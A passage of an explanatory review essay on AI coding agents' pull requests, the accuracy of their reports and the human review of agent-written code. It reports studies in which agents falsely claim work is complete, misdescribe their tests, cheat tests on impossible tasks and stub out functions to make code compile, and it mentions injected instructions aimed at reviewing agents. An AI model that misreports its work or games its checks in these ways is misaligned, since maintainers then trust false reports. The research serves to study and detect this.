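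The 1.7% is far below the 37% for work reports mainly because the program checked much less. If the payment agent had added tests and falsely written that they used the real card company, the score wouldn't have changed. In a sample that people had labelled, the program also missed nearly half of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not clear mismatches.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Those they accepted took an average of 55.8 hours with a mismatch and 16.0 hours without one. The link remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, task type and size of the change. They interpret this as a sign that unreliable descriptions undermine trust.

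I think missing work explains much of the gap in acceptance. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Copilot typically opens a pull request with a plan before it has written the code, so if it stops early, the description covers changes that don't exist. A maintainer would reject such a request even if its description were accurate. Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20 (62% against 82%).

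### Why similar texts can hide a false claim

Two other studies found that agents describe their changes about as well as people do. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 agent-written pull requests with 5,081 written by people. They used language models to turn each description and each code change into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measured how similar the two lists were. The average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people on one measure, and 0.825 and 0.782 on another.

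*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68). People's pull request descriptions matched the full set of commit messages slightly better than agents' did (0.88 against 0.86). But in agents' pull requests, the agent usually wrote both the description and the commit messages, so the two could agree and both be wrong.

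Similarity measures mostly capture what a text is about. The sentences "Payment tests passed against the real card company" and "Payment tests passed against the simulated card company" share seven of their eight words, so a simple measure based on shared words gives them a score of 0.875. The models in these studies are more sophisticated, but they still compare a whole description with a whole change, so one false sentence in a long and otherwise accurate description will hardly affect the score. Pham and Ghaleb warn that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

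Ogenrwot and Businge also included only merged pull requests, which excludes many of the worst descriptions. Their result is therefore compatible with both the 1.7% and the 37%. Agents usually describe the right change, but one claim about whether it works can still mislead a reviewer.

### Reports that admit failure

An agent's report deserves more trust when it admits unfinished work than when it claims completion. *AgentSWE* is a set of 25 tasks in which a coding agent has to build, extend or improve another agent. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked 61 final reports from these tasks against the agent's log, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. Nine reports conflicted with these records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

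In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. In another, GPT-5.5 described improvements from a later round of work, although the version delivered was an earlier one that didn't contain them.

The other 31 reports that asserted completion weren't necessarily right. Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if the agent's own records contradicted it, not if the software later failed on new cases. Programs that agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on new cases, yet 23 of the 42 reports on them asserted completion.

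If the nine false reports had been spread at random over all 61, the chance that none of them admitted a problem would be less than 2%. That calculation treats the reports as independent, but several came from the same model. Reports that admit failure also tend to make fewer claims, so they contain less that could turn out to be false. Still, a maintainer with little time should probably first check the reports that say "done".

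### What developers measure

Companies that build models also test how honestly those models report their coding work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

If this very large improvement carries over to everyday work, the 37% is out of date for current models. But a rate from a developer's own evaluation isn't comparable with one from ordinary sessions. The older model's 65.2% is well above any rate in the studies of real work, which suggests the evaluation is harder or graded more strictly.

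Anthropic has also found similar problems in other models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, as summarised by All Things How, says the model occasionally misled users about its work, particularly by claiming to have completed a task that was only partly finished. The same card describes coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of them, and on 12.5% when its instructions told it not to. The November card for Mythos 5.2 also has sections on honesty and impossible tasks, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

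### Why agents make false claims

An agent may misread the evidence it has. One agent in Yang's collection ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output that contained the word "Checked". It saw the message "No fixes applied" and reported "All clean." The message meant only that the checker had changed nothing, and a later check found a formatting error. In cases like this, the mismatch is easy to establish because the log contains both the evidence and the incorrect claim. The cause is harder to establish, and Tang and colleagues couldn't determine it for about 48% of the misreports they found.

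An agent can also read a test result correctly but claim more than the test showed, which is the best-documented cause of misreporting. In one session, an agent repaired a plugin that froze when its host program started. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the host, which took 19 milliseconds, and told the user that the plugin should now "start normally", but it froze again when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. In four of the six false reports about newly built programs in *AgentSWE*, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The payment service's work report has the same weakness and would break the Linux kernel's rule on stating what an assistant couldn't do.

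Neither explanation accounts for why the errors so often make the work look more finished than it is. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and confident statements of completion, because honest reporting is harder to measure. The evidence for this is indirect. The admitted errors are inconclusive because users are more likely to challenge a false "done" than an overly modest report. The nine false reports in *AgentSWE* are better evidence because the researchers didn't rely on complaints to find them.

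Training has also had this effect on a different kind of model. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which predicts what a computer will output when an agent acts. During training, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. A coding agent could learn the same habit if a similar judge scores its reports.

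The results on the impossible tasks also fit this explanation. Opus 4.7 cheated much less when its instructions prohibited cheating, so it was often able to avoid cheating but didn't do so by default. But cheating on a test is different from misdescribing the result, and none of these studies tested whether changing an agent's rewards changes how it reports its work.

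## Does more information from the agent improve human review?

A reviewer can catch a false claim before anyone merges the change, but most agent-written pull requests on GitHub show no sign of human review. No published trial seems to have tested whether people judge agent-written changes better when they have more information from the agent's session. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with labels, explanations and AI reviewers.

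### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

The real human share is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything, which was common before agents. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, cite a study of Google in which most changes had one reviewer and no comments beyond the approval.

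Projects also differ in how much they review. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones. But about 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human pull requests. The researchers counted most other comments as review, including "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me).

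Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, used the same dataset but separated pull requests by whose account opened them. When a developer worked with an agent and opened the pull request personally, 79% of the merged ones had no comment or review from anyone else, compared with 20% of merged pull requests made without an agent. When the agent opened the pull request from its own account, only 1.3% had no comment or review from a person.

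The definition of a review probably explains much of this gap. The researchers didn't count comments from whoever opened the pull request, so if Copilot opens it, the person who gave Copilot the task counts as an outside reviewer. But if a developer runs Claude Code and opens the pull request under their own name, their checking doesn't count, even if they read every line.

The results for newcomers, who had no existing code in the project, are more worrying. Among people who worked without an agent, newcomers received slightly more reviews per merged pull request than the project's main authors (5.5 against 5.0). Among people who worked with one, newcomers received fewer (0.15 against 0.62). The researchers suspect that newcomers used agents for easy tasks, but didn't check. Both studies use data from 2025 or earlier, before this year's surge in agent-written pull requests.

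### What people ask that AI reviewers don't

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that reviews by teams at Microsoft were less about defects than people expected. The reviews also spread knowledge and produced alternative solutions, and most of the difficulty was in understanding the change.

AI reviewers make a narrower range of comments than human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the opening comments of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement to the code or reported a defect. Human reviewers often did the same, but 31% of their comments on human-written code asked questions to understand it, such as why the author was removing a particular test credential.

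On agents' code, such questions made up only 17% of people's comments. This may be because agents' changes are easier to understand, or because reviewers don't expect a useful answer. In one conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one. Eleven turns later, the reviewer wished it had said so before offering "to do something that you cannot do".

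An AI reviewer of the payment fix might notice that the service doesn't reject a blank key. It would be less likely to ask why keys last 48 hours. If no person asks either, the pull request may never include the reason.

### Eleven things a reviewer may need to know

To find out what reviewers need, Pascarella and colleagues analysed 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, taken from three large open-source projects. They sorted the questions into seven needs. The most common was knowing whether an alternative solution would work, followed by knowing whether the reviewer had understood the change correctly and why the author had made it. The median wait for a reply was under seven hours for every need.

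Those reviewers were asking questions of human authors. Estes and colleagues added four needs that become more pressing when the author is an agent, and rated eleven in total. For each need, the table gives an example question about the payment service and shows what a session log can supply.

| Need | Possible question | What the log can supply | Does it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative solutions | Wouldn't a database lock be simpler? | Edits the agent discarded, and the checks that followed | Partly |
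| Correct understanding | Does every retry carry the same key? | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit | Partly |
| Rationale | Why 48 hours? | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit | Partly |
| Code context | Where else do we use this function? | Files the agent read but didn't change, and search results it never opened | Partly |
| Necessity | Do we need a new table? | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit | Partly |
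| Specialised expertise | Who knows the card company's rules? | Nothing | No |
| Splitting | Could the table be a separate change? | Edits grouped by the goal they served | Partly |
| Evidence of testing* | What did the tests exercise? | Checks after the last edit, and their results | Partly |
| Impact and completeness* | Do refunds still work? | Whether the agent looked for other code that uses what it changed | Partly |
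| Match between description and code* | Are the promised tests here? | Claims in the agent's last message, compared with recorded events | Partly |
| Provenance* | Which model did this, and what was it told? | The agent, the model and the original request | Directly |

*Added by Estes and colleagues.

The original seven come only from questions that reviewers wrote down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, suggests that reviewers also want things no log contains. Respondents were willing to spend time on an agent's pull request if it was limited in scope, gave reasons specific to the project and had testing beyond the automatic checks. A log can help with the reasons and testing, but respondents also wanted a contributor who would answer questions and somebody who would look after the code once it was merged, and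 both of those require a person.

### From a long log to a short summary

Few reviewers will read a log of a hundred tool calls. Estes and colleagues propose a program that extracts the useful parts and posts them beside the code change:

1. It numbers every step in the log.
2. It classifies the steps as file views, searches, commands, edits, reversals of edits, test runs or the agent's final message. It also records whether each command succeeded and which tests failed.
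3. Fixed rules select the evidence for each need. For alternative solutions, for example, the program looks for edits that the agent later undid.
4. Each item in the summary cites the steps it came from. A checker confirms that those steps exist and contain the quoted text, command or file name.
5. The summary labels the agent's reasoning as its explanation and keeps it apart from what the tools recorded.
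6. For each check after the last edit, the summary says whether it was one of the project's own tests or a script the agent wrote. It also says whether the agent changed the check between runs.
7. Someone or something removes passwords, internal addresses and other sensitive text before the summary appears on the pull request.

For the payment service, the result might be:

The agent added a database lock, then removed it after its own load script stalled (steps 31 to 44). The project's own payment tests passed after the last edit (step 71). A search found three other uses of the payment function, and the agent opened one of them (steps 18 and 19). According to the agent, keys must last longer than the app keeps resending (step 52).

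A reviewer who was about to suggest a lock would see that the agent had already tried one. She might also open the two files that the agent skipped. The distinction in step 6 between the agent's tests and the project's existing tests matters because an agent can write a test based on the same misunderstanding as its code. An existing test can also miss the problem, but the agent didn't design it around the new code.

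The checker in step 4 confirms that the agent wrote a sentence but doesn't check whether it is true. Fixed rules can compare "all tests pass" with the recorded test runs, but they can't assess a claim such as "this handles every retry". Estes and colleagues suggest that a small language model could pick out such claims for comparison with the log, though the model would make some errors of its own.

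The example also has two gaps. The summary correctly reports that the project's own tests passed, but the reviewer still doesn't learn that the card company was simulated, because the rules identify who wrote a test and not what it connected to. The rules also take reasons only from the agent's reasoning and instructions only from the original request. The engineer mentioned the 24 hours later in the session, so the program could miss the remark unless the agent repeated it. Adding a rule to collect the user's later messages would be an easy improvement, and especially useful because many logs omit the agent's reasoning.

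### Labels and prompts

The simplest extra information is a label saying that an AI wrote the code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented tool called CodeForgeAI and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so differences in the code couldn't explain any difference in how they reviewed it.

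Participants looked longer at labelled code, by about 5 seconds (33%) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length whether or not the code was labelled, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness, though several participants had said they reviewed the labelled code more carefully.

Fourteen participants used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code did what it asked, seven used it as an explanation of the code, and two did both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, which may account for some of the extra time. The researchers always showed the label and prompt together, so they couldn't separate their effects.

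The label also changed how some people interpreted odd code. One game developer said that strangely complex code written by a person probably had a reason behind it, but that the same code from an AI would just look strange. That reviewer might question the payment service's table of keys, and doing so would be useful if the pull request contained the reason for the table.

We can't tell from this experiment whether labels improve decisions. The researchers planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't measure how many each participant found. Longer looking could mean people found more faults, or just that they hesitated.

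### Explanations and trust

Explanations might help reviewers judge code, or they might just make reviewers more confident in it. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) had 34 participants decide whether to accept real code changes with the help of an AI reviewer. At the lowest level of explanation, the AI only recommended accepting or rejecting the change. The middle level added review comments, and the highest also highlighted the most important lines and explained why they mattered.

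Participants trusted the fullest explanations most, at 3.99 out of 5, but they agreed with the AI's recommendations most often (89%) when explanations had a middle level of detail. Trust and agreement were both lowest without an explanation. The researchers suggest that detailed explanations may have given people more to question. The time people took didn't differ significantly between levels.

The study measured trust, agreement, time and people's reasons, but not whether they made the right decision. Following 89% of recommendations is good only if the AI is nearly always right. So the study shows that fuller explanations can raise trust, but not whether they also improve accuracy. To find out, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations and count how often people rejected them. The AI in this study was also explaining its review of someone else's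 code. An agent that explains its own code is justifying its own work, and its explanation may contain the same mistake as the code.

### What AI reviewers do with a full log

Researchers have measured accuracy for AI reviewers because they can compare the reviewers' verdicts with test results. *R2E-Gym* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to judge whether an agent had solved a software problem. The model was right 68.0% of the time when it saw only the code change and 71.8% when it also saw the agent's log. Removing the agent's reasoning from the log lowered accuracy to 68.8%, so much of the benefit came from the reasoning.

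The agent's reasoning could also mislead the model. The model judged one failed attempt correct, giving most weight to passages where the agent said the fix worked and covered the unusual cases. This is a single example from an older model, but it supports the proposal to separate an agent's explanations from recorded results.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI reviewers that hadn't been trained for this task. The main set was 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed tests that neither the agent nor the reviewers saw. In 76 of those failures, the agent had left out something the task required.

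One task was to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false for a certain search option. The agent added a check for those two values and a new test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to "true", so Django still accepted 1. A reviewer would see a sensible check in the right place, and a tidy log might contain no sign of the bug.

The full log did not give any of the six reviewers its best balance between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. One reviewer, Qwen-32B, caught only 17% of the omissions when given the full log. Reviewers caught more failures when the evidence was organised into a summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible missing work, but they also rejected more correct changes. The summary was made without checking whether any work was really missing.

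The table compares this summary with the hidden test results on 122 attempts that the researchers hadn't used to design the evidence. For each type of evidence, it gives the share of failed attempts the reviewer caught and the share of correct attempts it wrongly rejected.

| Reviewer | Summary: caught | Summary: wrongly rejected | Hidden tests: caught | Hidden tests: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
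| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The right-hand columns are less surprising given that the hidden tests decided which attempts counted as correct. A reviewer who saw the test results had practically been told the answer. Guo and colleagues present these columns as an upper limit, since no real project has such tests. The columns do show that these reviewers could usually use decisive evidence when they had it, and that their problem otherwise was a lack of such evidence.

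The researchers also tried a version that a real project could use. A model wrote a new test from the description of the problem, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the old code. The system then ran the test on the agent's version and sent unresolved cases to the smallest reviewer. It caught 76% of the failed attempts but rejected 66% of the correct ones. Code that failed a generated test was wrong 82% of the time, but code that passed was right only 30% of the time. Passing a generated test for the payment service would be similarly weak evidence if the test repeated a payment after only one second, as the shop's existing tests do.

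People may do better than these AI reviewers with the same material, since they may know the project and can ask the engineer what the tests covered. They may also do worse, because they have less patience for a long log. But an unchecked warning that something might be missing could plausibly affect people the same way, leading them to catch more mistakes and send back more good work.

### The missing human trial

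Estes and colleagues propose a trial with human reviewers but don't report one. Reviewers would see real agent-written pull requests with the code change alone, the raw log or the extracted summary. The main measure would be how often they approved incorrect changes. The researchers also plan to measure how well reviewers understood the change, how long they took and whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

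No such trial seems to have appeared since the proposal was published in November 2026. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also draws on a survey of 239 practitioners, likewise leaves it to future experiments to show whether summaries of a change's origin, statements of ownership or human-validated tests affect approvals.

The proposed main measure is good, but reviewers could score well on it by rejecting every change, so the trial should also count how often they reject correct ones, as Guo and colleagues did. It should include cases like the Django fix, where the log looks reassuring but the code is wrong, because a summary that helps with most changes could still lead reviewers to approve more changes of this kind.

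## Can people stay in charge of software whose code they do not read?

Better information might help people review agents' code, but some developers think people should stop reviewing most of it. Others insist that at least one person must understand every change. Their disagreement affects what an agent should leave behind, because someone who doesn't read the code has to rely on the tests, records and explanations.

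### The case against human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now do everything teams want from a review: find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes. A human reviewer usually reads only the diff, while an agent can also read the whole file, its tests and its history, and then try out a fix. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

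Monperrus's best argument is that when a person must approve the code an agent writes, review becomes a bottleneck that only appears to protect against errors. Agents produce long, plausible changes whose errors may show up only when someone runs the code or traces it in detail. The reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it. As agents write more, the review queue grows and each change gets less attention.

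Under Monperrus's plan, independent agents would approve ordinary features, bug fixes and updates. People would decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. They would also step in when an agent reported that it was unsure.

But evidence that people miss deep bugs doesn't show that agents find them. Monperrus reports no new experiment, and much of the evidence comes from benchmarks in which agents fix bugs rather than judge someone else's fix. The AI reviewers that Guo and colleagues tested weren't good at judging fixes, though newer models may do better.

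To catch silent errors, Monperrus proposes having several agents review a change and requiring them all to agree. Three reviewers that each missed 30% of faults would all miss the same fault only 2.7% of the time if their misses were independent, but 30% of the time if they always missed the same faults. Monperrus recommends specialised models for security reviews, and concedes that nobody has a complete defence against changes containing instructions for the reviewing agent to approve them.

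The plan also depends on recognising which changes are risky. The shop maintainer changed only one number when cutting 48 hours to one, so a reviewing agent would probably have treated the change as routine unless it could read why the number was 48. Monperrus wants design documents and decision records to protect the architecture, so a team that follows this advice needs better handovers than a team that reads its code.

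### An owner for every change

Osmani (2026), who helps build a coding tool, takes a more moderate view in *The Code Nobody Reads*. Osmani thinks every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that person needn't read every line. How soon a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

A button in the wrong colour is easy to notice and fix. The payment service is hard to check, because a realistic test has to repeat a payment many hours later and involve the real card company. A double charge is also hard to undo, and a leak of customers' card details would be impossible to undo. By Osmani's reasoning, a person should read the payment fix carefully, even if most of the shop's code doesn't need that attention.

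Willison (2026) quotes Osmani and two colleagues on how the Claude Code team reviews its own work. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise way to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

Osmani's figures from Anthropic support the need for both automated review and caution. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Osmani doubts that anyone reads eight times as much code carefully. An automated reviewer now checks nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests with substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The reviewer can't approve pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

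The 1% measures only false alarms, not missed bugs. Osmani cites an analysis by Anthropic which found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since the company's existing process had missed all of them, but automated review would still have missed the other two-thirds. Osmani also points out that only 14% of the 570 review comments Bacchelli and Bird classified at Microsoft were about defects, so an agent that finds bugs replaces only part of what a review did.

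As with the Linux kernel's sign-off, naming an owner prevents mistakes only if that person can assess the change.

### The case for understanding each change

Schuster (2026) argues in *Design for Understandability* that understanding matters more when models write the code. In a talk at Google, Schuster warned that engineers in a very large codebase can get into the habit of changing the code and hoping the tests pass. A model working for such engineers adds complexity very quickly.

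Schuster's remedy is to design software so that people can understand it. One method is design by contract, in which programmers state what each part of a program requires and guarantees. Another is to write down invariants, conditions that must always hold. For the payment service, an invariant might be that a key is kept until its payment can no longer be retried. A person who knows this can judge a change to the 48-hour setting without reading the code that stores the keys. People can therefore understand a change without reading all of it, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

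jbohnslav, in *code review in the age of agents*, gives a practical reason to keep a person who understands the code: the agent will be unavailable someday, or will fail to fix a bug. A team whose agent wrote an internal tool in the programming language Rust is in trouble if none of its members know Rust. A reviewing agent may also not know that a colleague is halfway through related work, or that a certain part of the system mustn't break before Tuesday's deadline.

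These are good arguments for having someone who can take over, but less convincing ones for requiring one person to understand each change when it is made, because people forget, as the shop's engineer did.

Human reviewers can still be selective when agents write the code. Microsoft reports that its .NET team, which keeps full ownership of everything it ships, received 878 pull requests from Copilot's coding agent in one repository over ten months. The team merged 535, or 61%. Some of the others may have been waiting or no longer needed, rather than rejected.

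### How developers supervise agents

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of 13 experienced developers using agents on their own tasks. Nine were working within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code, but watched the agent's decisions and the program's output instead. Two of these three refused to let the agent install certain outside libraries, and the third used a debugger to trace a fault. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

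So the developers who read least were the ones who knew least about the task. This is understandable, since they would have learned less from reading, but it left the code without an expert check. Each observation lasted only 45 minutes, and the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

A year later, *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 developers and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. Developers put much of their effort into the plan, then either monitored the agent or left it to work. One said he sometimes watched YouTube while it ran. When the agent finished, they reviewed the result and corrected it, either with new instructions or by hand. Some then updated the project's instruction files for the next task.

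Some developers came to understand the software by planning it. One settled the features, architecture and technical decisions before the agent wrote any code. Another gave the agent an outline of the program so they would know its design. But a participant in the observations warned that a plan can't contain everything they want, so the agent guesses the rest, and they notice the guesses only when they review the result.

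Park and colleagues chose the discussions with the most descriptions of supervision, so careful developers are probably overrepresented. Still, their findings suggest that a handover could easily include the plan a person discussed and approved, which is good evidence of what they wanted. The agent can add the guesses it made while working.

### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

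*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes the operator of a platform for a healthcare practice who had to supervise coding agents without reading their code. She had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built the platform alone. The agents wrote the software, which helped staff with notes, scheduling and payroll and handled backups and access control. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of decision logs, audit reports, incident records and working notes.

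A change normally went through these steps:

1. The agent read a rulebook, the current lists of tasks and problems, and instructions for recurring jobs.
2. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach.
3. The agent wrote the code, and the change had to pass the project's tests.
4. A separate agent reviewed the change without access to the conversation that had produced it.
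5. The operator tried the feature in a private copy of the platform.
6. The change went live only if she approved it.

The agents had no access to the practice's real data. The operator could start fresh agents to look for problems across the whole system, or ask models from several companies about a difficult decision. Each model answered without seeing the others' replies. When she confirmed a fault, an agent fixed it and looked for similar ones elsewhere. Agents could propose lessons for future sessions, but she decided which ones to keep.

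Before she trusted a passing test, she had the fault it was meant to detect recreated and confirmed that the test then failed. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the project's checks with four outside sets of security guidance and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is a respectable result for a system that grew by trial and error, but it doesn't establish that the platform was secure.

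The most serious failures were in the checks themselves. Several backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If only eight of ten checks returned results and all eight passed, such a report would show 100%.

The worst incident began when a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure. Its repeated attempts at automatic repair disrupted the platform. A similar monitor on the payment service might treat a thirty-second wait for the card company as a crash and restart the service during a charge.

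Ferris and Bonilla identify four things to establish about any check:

- whether it observes the intended outcome or just something easier to measure
- whether there is evidence that it ran
- whether missing results stay visible
- whether a wrong result can trigger harmful action before someone intervenes

The operator controlled what the agents could access, what they carried into later sessions and what went live. She could also judge the parts of the software she could try herself, but she depended on other software's reports for backups and audits. The reviewing agents didn't fully solve this, because they came from the same model family as the builder and could miss the same problems.

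This is a single case with nothing to compare it to, and the operator helped create the process she described. Ferris and Bonilla didn't test whether anyone else could take over. A successor would inherit the rulebook and decision logs, which is more than most users of the agents leave behind, but would have no colleague who understood the code.

### Bun's move to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he describes supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. They translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days for around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

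Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude before it wrote any code. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, PORTING.md, which matched patterns in Zig with their Rust equivalents. Agents also produced a table, LIFETIMES.tsv, listing how long the program needs each piece of data in memory. Sumner read both, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

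One agent translated each file, and two others reviewed the translation for errors. When the agents had to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. That rule made sense for a translation, where the right behaviour was already known, but it would be a poor one for the payment service, where a comment may be the only explanation of the 48 hours.

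Nobody read all of the million added lines. Sumner read much of the Rust alongside the Zig, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and enforcing the guides. He merged the change once Bun's existing tests had passed on every platform and he had made sure that none had been skipped. On one platform, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks.

Kelley (2026) objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that these tests missed the bugs in the Zig version, so they couldn't be good enough to catch those in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig and so has an interest in the dispute, and calling the Rust "unreviewed" leaves out both the reviewing agents and Sumner's own reading. A translation also has a narrower aim than new software, which is to preserve what the old program did, including behaviour that the tests cover well, and Rust's compiler makes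 checks that Zig's didn't.

But the objection is partly right. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, and the team has fixed all of them. In one, an agent copied a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the instruction inside it, but Rust leaves the instruction out of the released version. A person could easily miss the difference even with the two versions side by side.

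Another regression shows how unfinished work can get lost in a handover. An agent set a value to 64 and wrote in a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase, but nobody replaced it before the merge. The original value had allowed 8.4 million file names. The placeholder allowed about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded that. The agent's comment was accurate, but it was one comment in a million lines of code. The placeholder should also have been on a list of unfinished work that someone had to clear before the merge.

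Sumner reports that the Rust code feels very similar to the Zig code, and that anyone who understood the old version can understand the new one. That is plausible, because the team kept the program's structure and the people who knew it, and so kept what Naur calls their theory of the program. A new maintainer who never worked on the Zig version lacks that theory, and the old code will become a less useful guide as the team rewrites the Rust in a more natural style.

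Willison noted on 19 July that the port was already running inside Claude Code on millions of devices, although the Bun project had released it only as a test version.

### GitHub's gradual replacement

GitHub used Copilot to rebuild the software that runs Copilot's own agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the rewrite produced 800,000 lines of Rust and that one this large wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says headlines credited it to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use.

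GitHub replaced the TypeScript code in its Copilot runtime with Rust in stages, rather than all at once as Bun's agents did. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. A connecting layer let the old and new code work together, so GitHub could keep shipping releases throughout.

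The pull requests are a useful part of the handover because a maintainer can trace a fault to one stage of the work. They were also large, averaging about 6,250 lines if all 800,000 lines arrived through them. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,600 hours, or 40 full working weeks, to read everything. The reviewers must have shared the reading, skimmed the code or relied heavily on the tests, so we can't tell from the number of pull requests how many people at GitHub understand the new code well enough to maintain it.

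### Software rebuilt from its documents

*Design Docs Are All You Need* (2026) goes further by no longer treating code as the lasting product. It describes SMART, a tool that predicts how fast machine-learning systems will run on particular hardware. The main repository holds 50 design documents, about 9,000 lines in total, and almost no code. People make changes only by editing these documents.

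For each new version, agents work out how the documents depend on each other. A coordinating agent then gives each document to a separate coding agent, starting with the ones that others depend on. It logs the passages that agents found hard to interpret and the bugs they found in earlier parts. People use this log to decide which documents to clarify. A complete rebuild takes 1.5 to 3 hours and costs about $100.

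The argument for rebuilding uses this definition of technical debt:

debt = ‖G(new specification, old code) − G(new specification)‖

G is whoever writes the code, a person or an agent. The double bars stand for the distance between the program G produces by patching the old code and the one G would produce from the new specification alone. If the team always starts from the specification, the two programs are the same and the debt is zero.

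That result follows from the definition and doesn't show that the software is good. The documents can become confused or outdated too. An agent may also write a different program each time, so there is no single ideal version to measure the distance from. The argument is still useful for showing that a guess survives the next rebuild only if someone writes it into a document. If the shop rebuilt its payment service this way and the documents didn't mention the 48 hours, the next version might keep keys for one hour.

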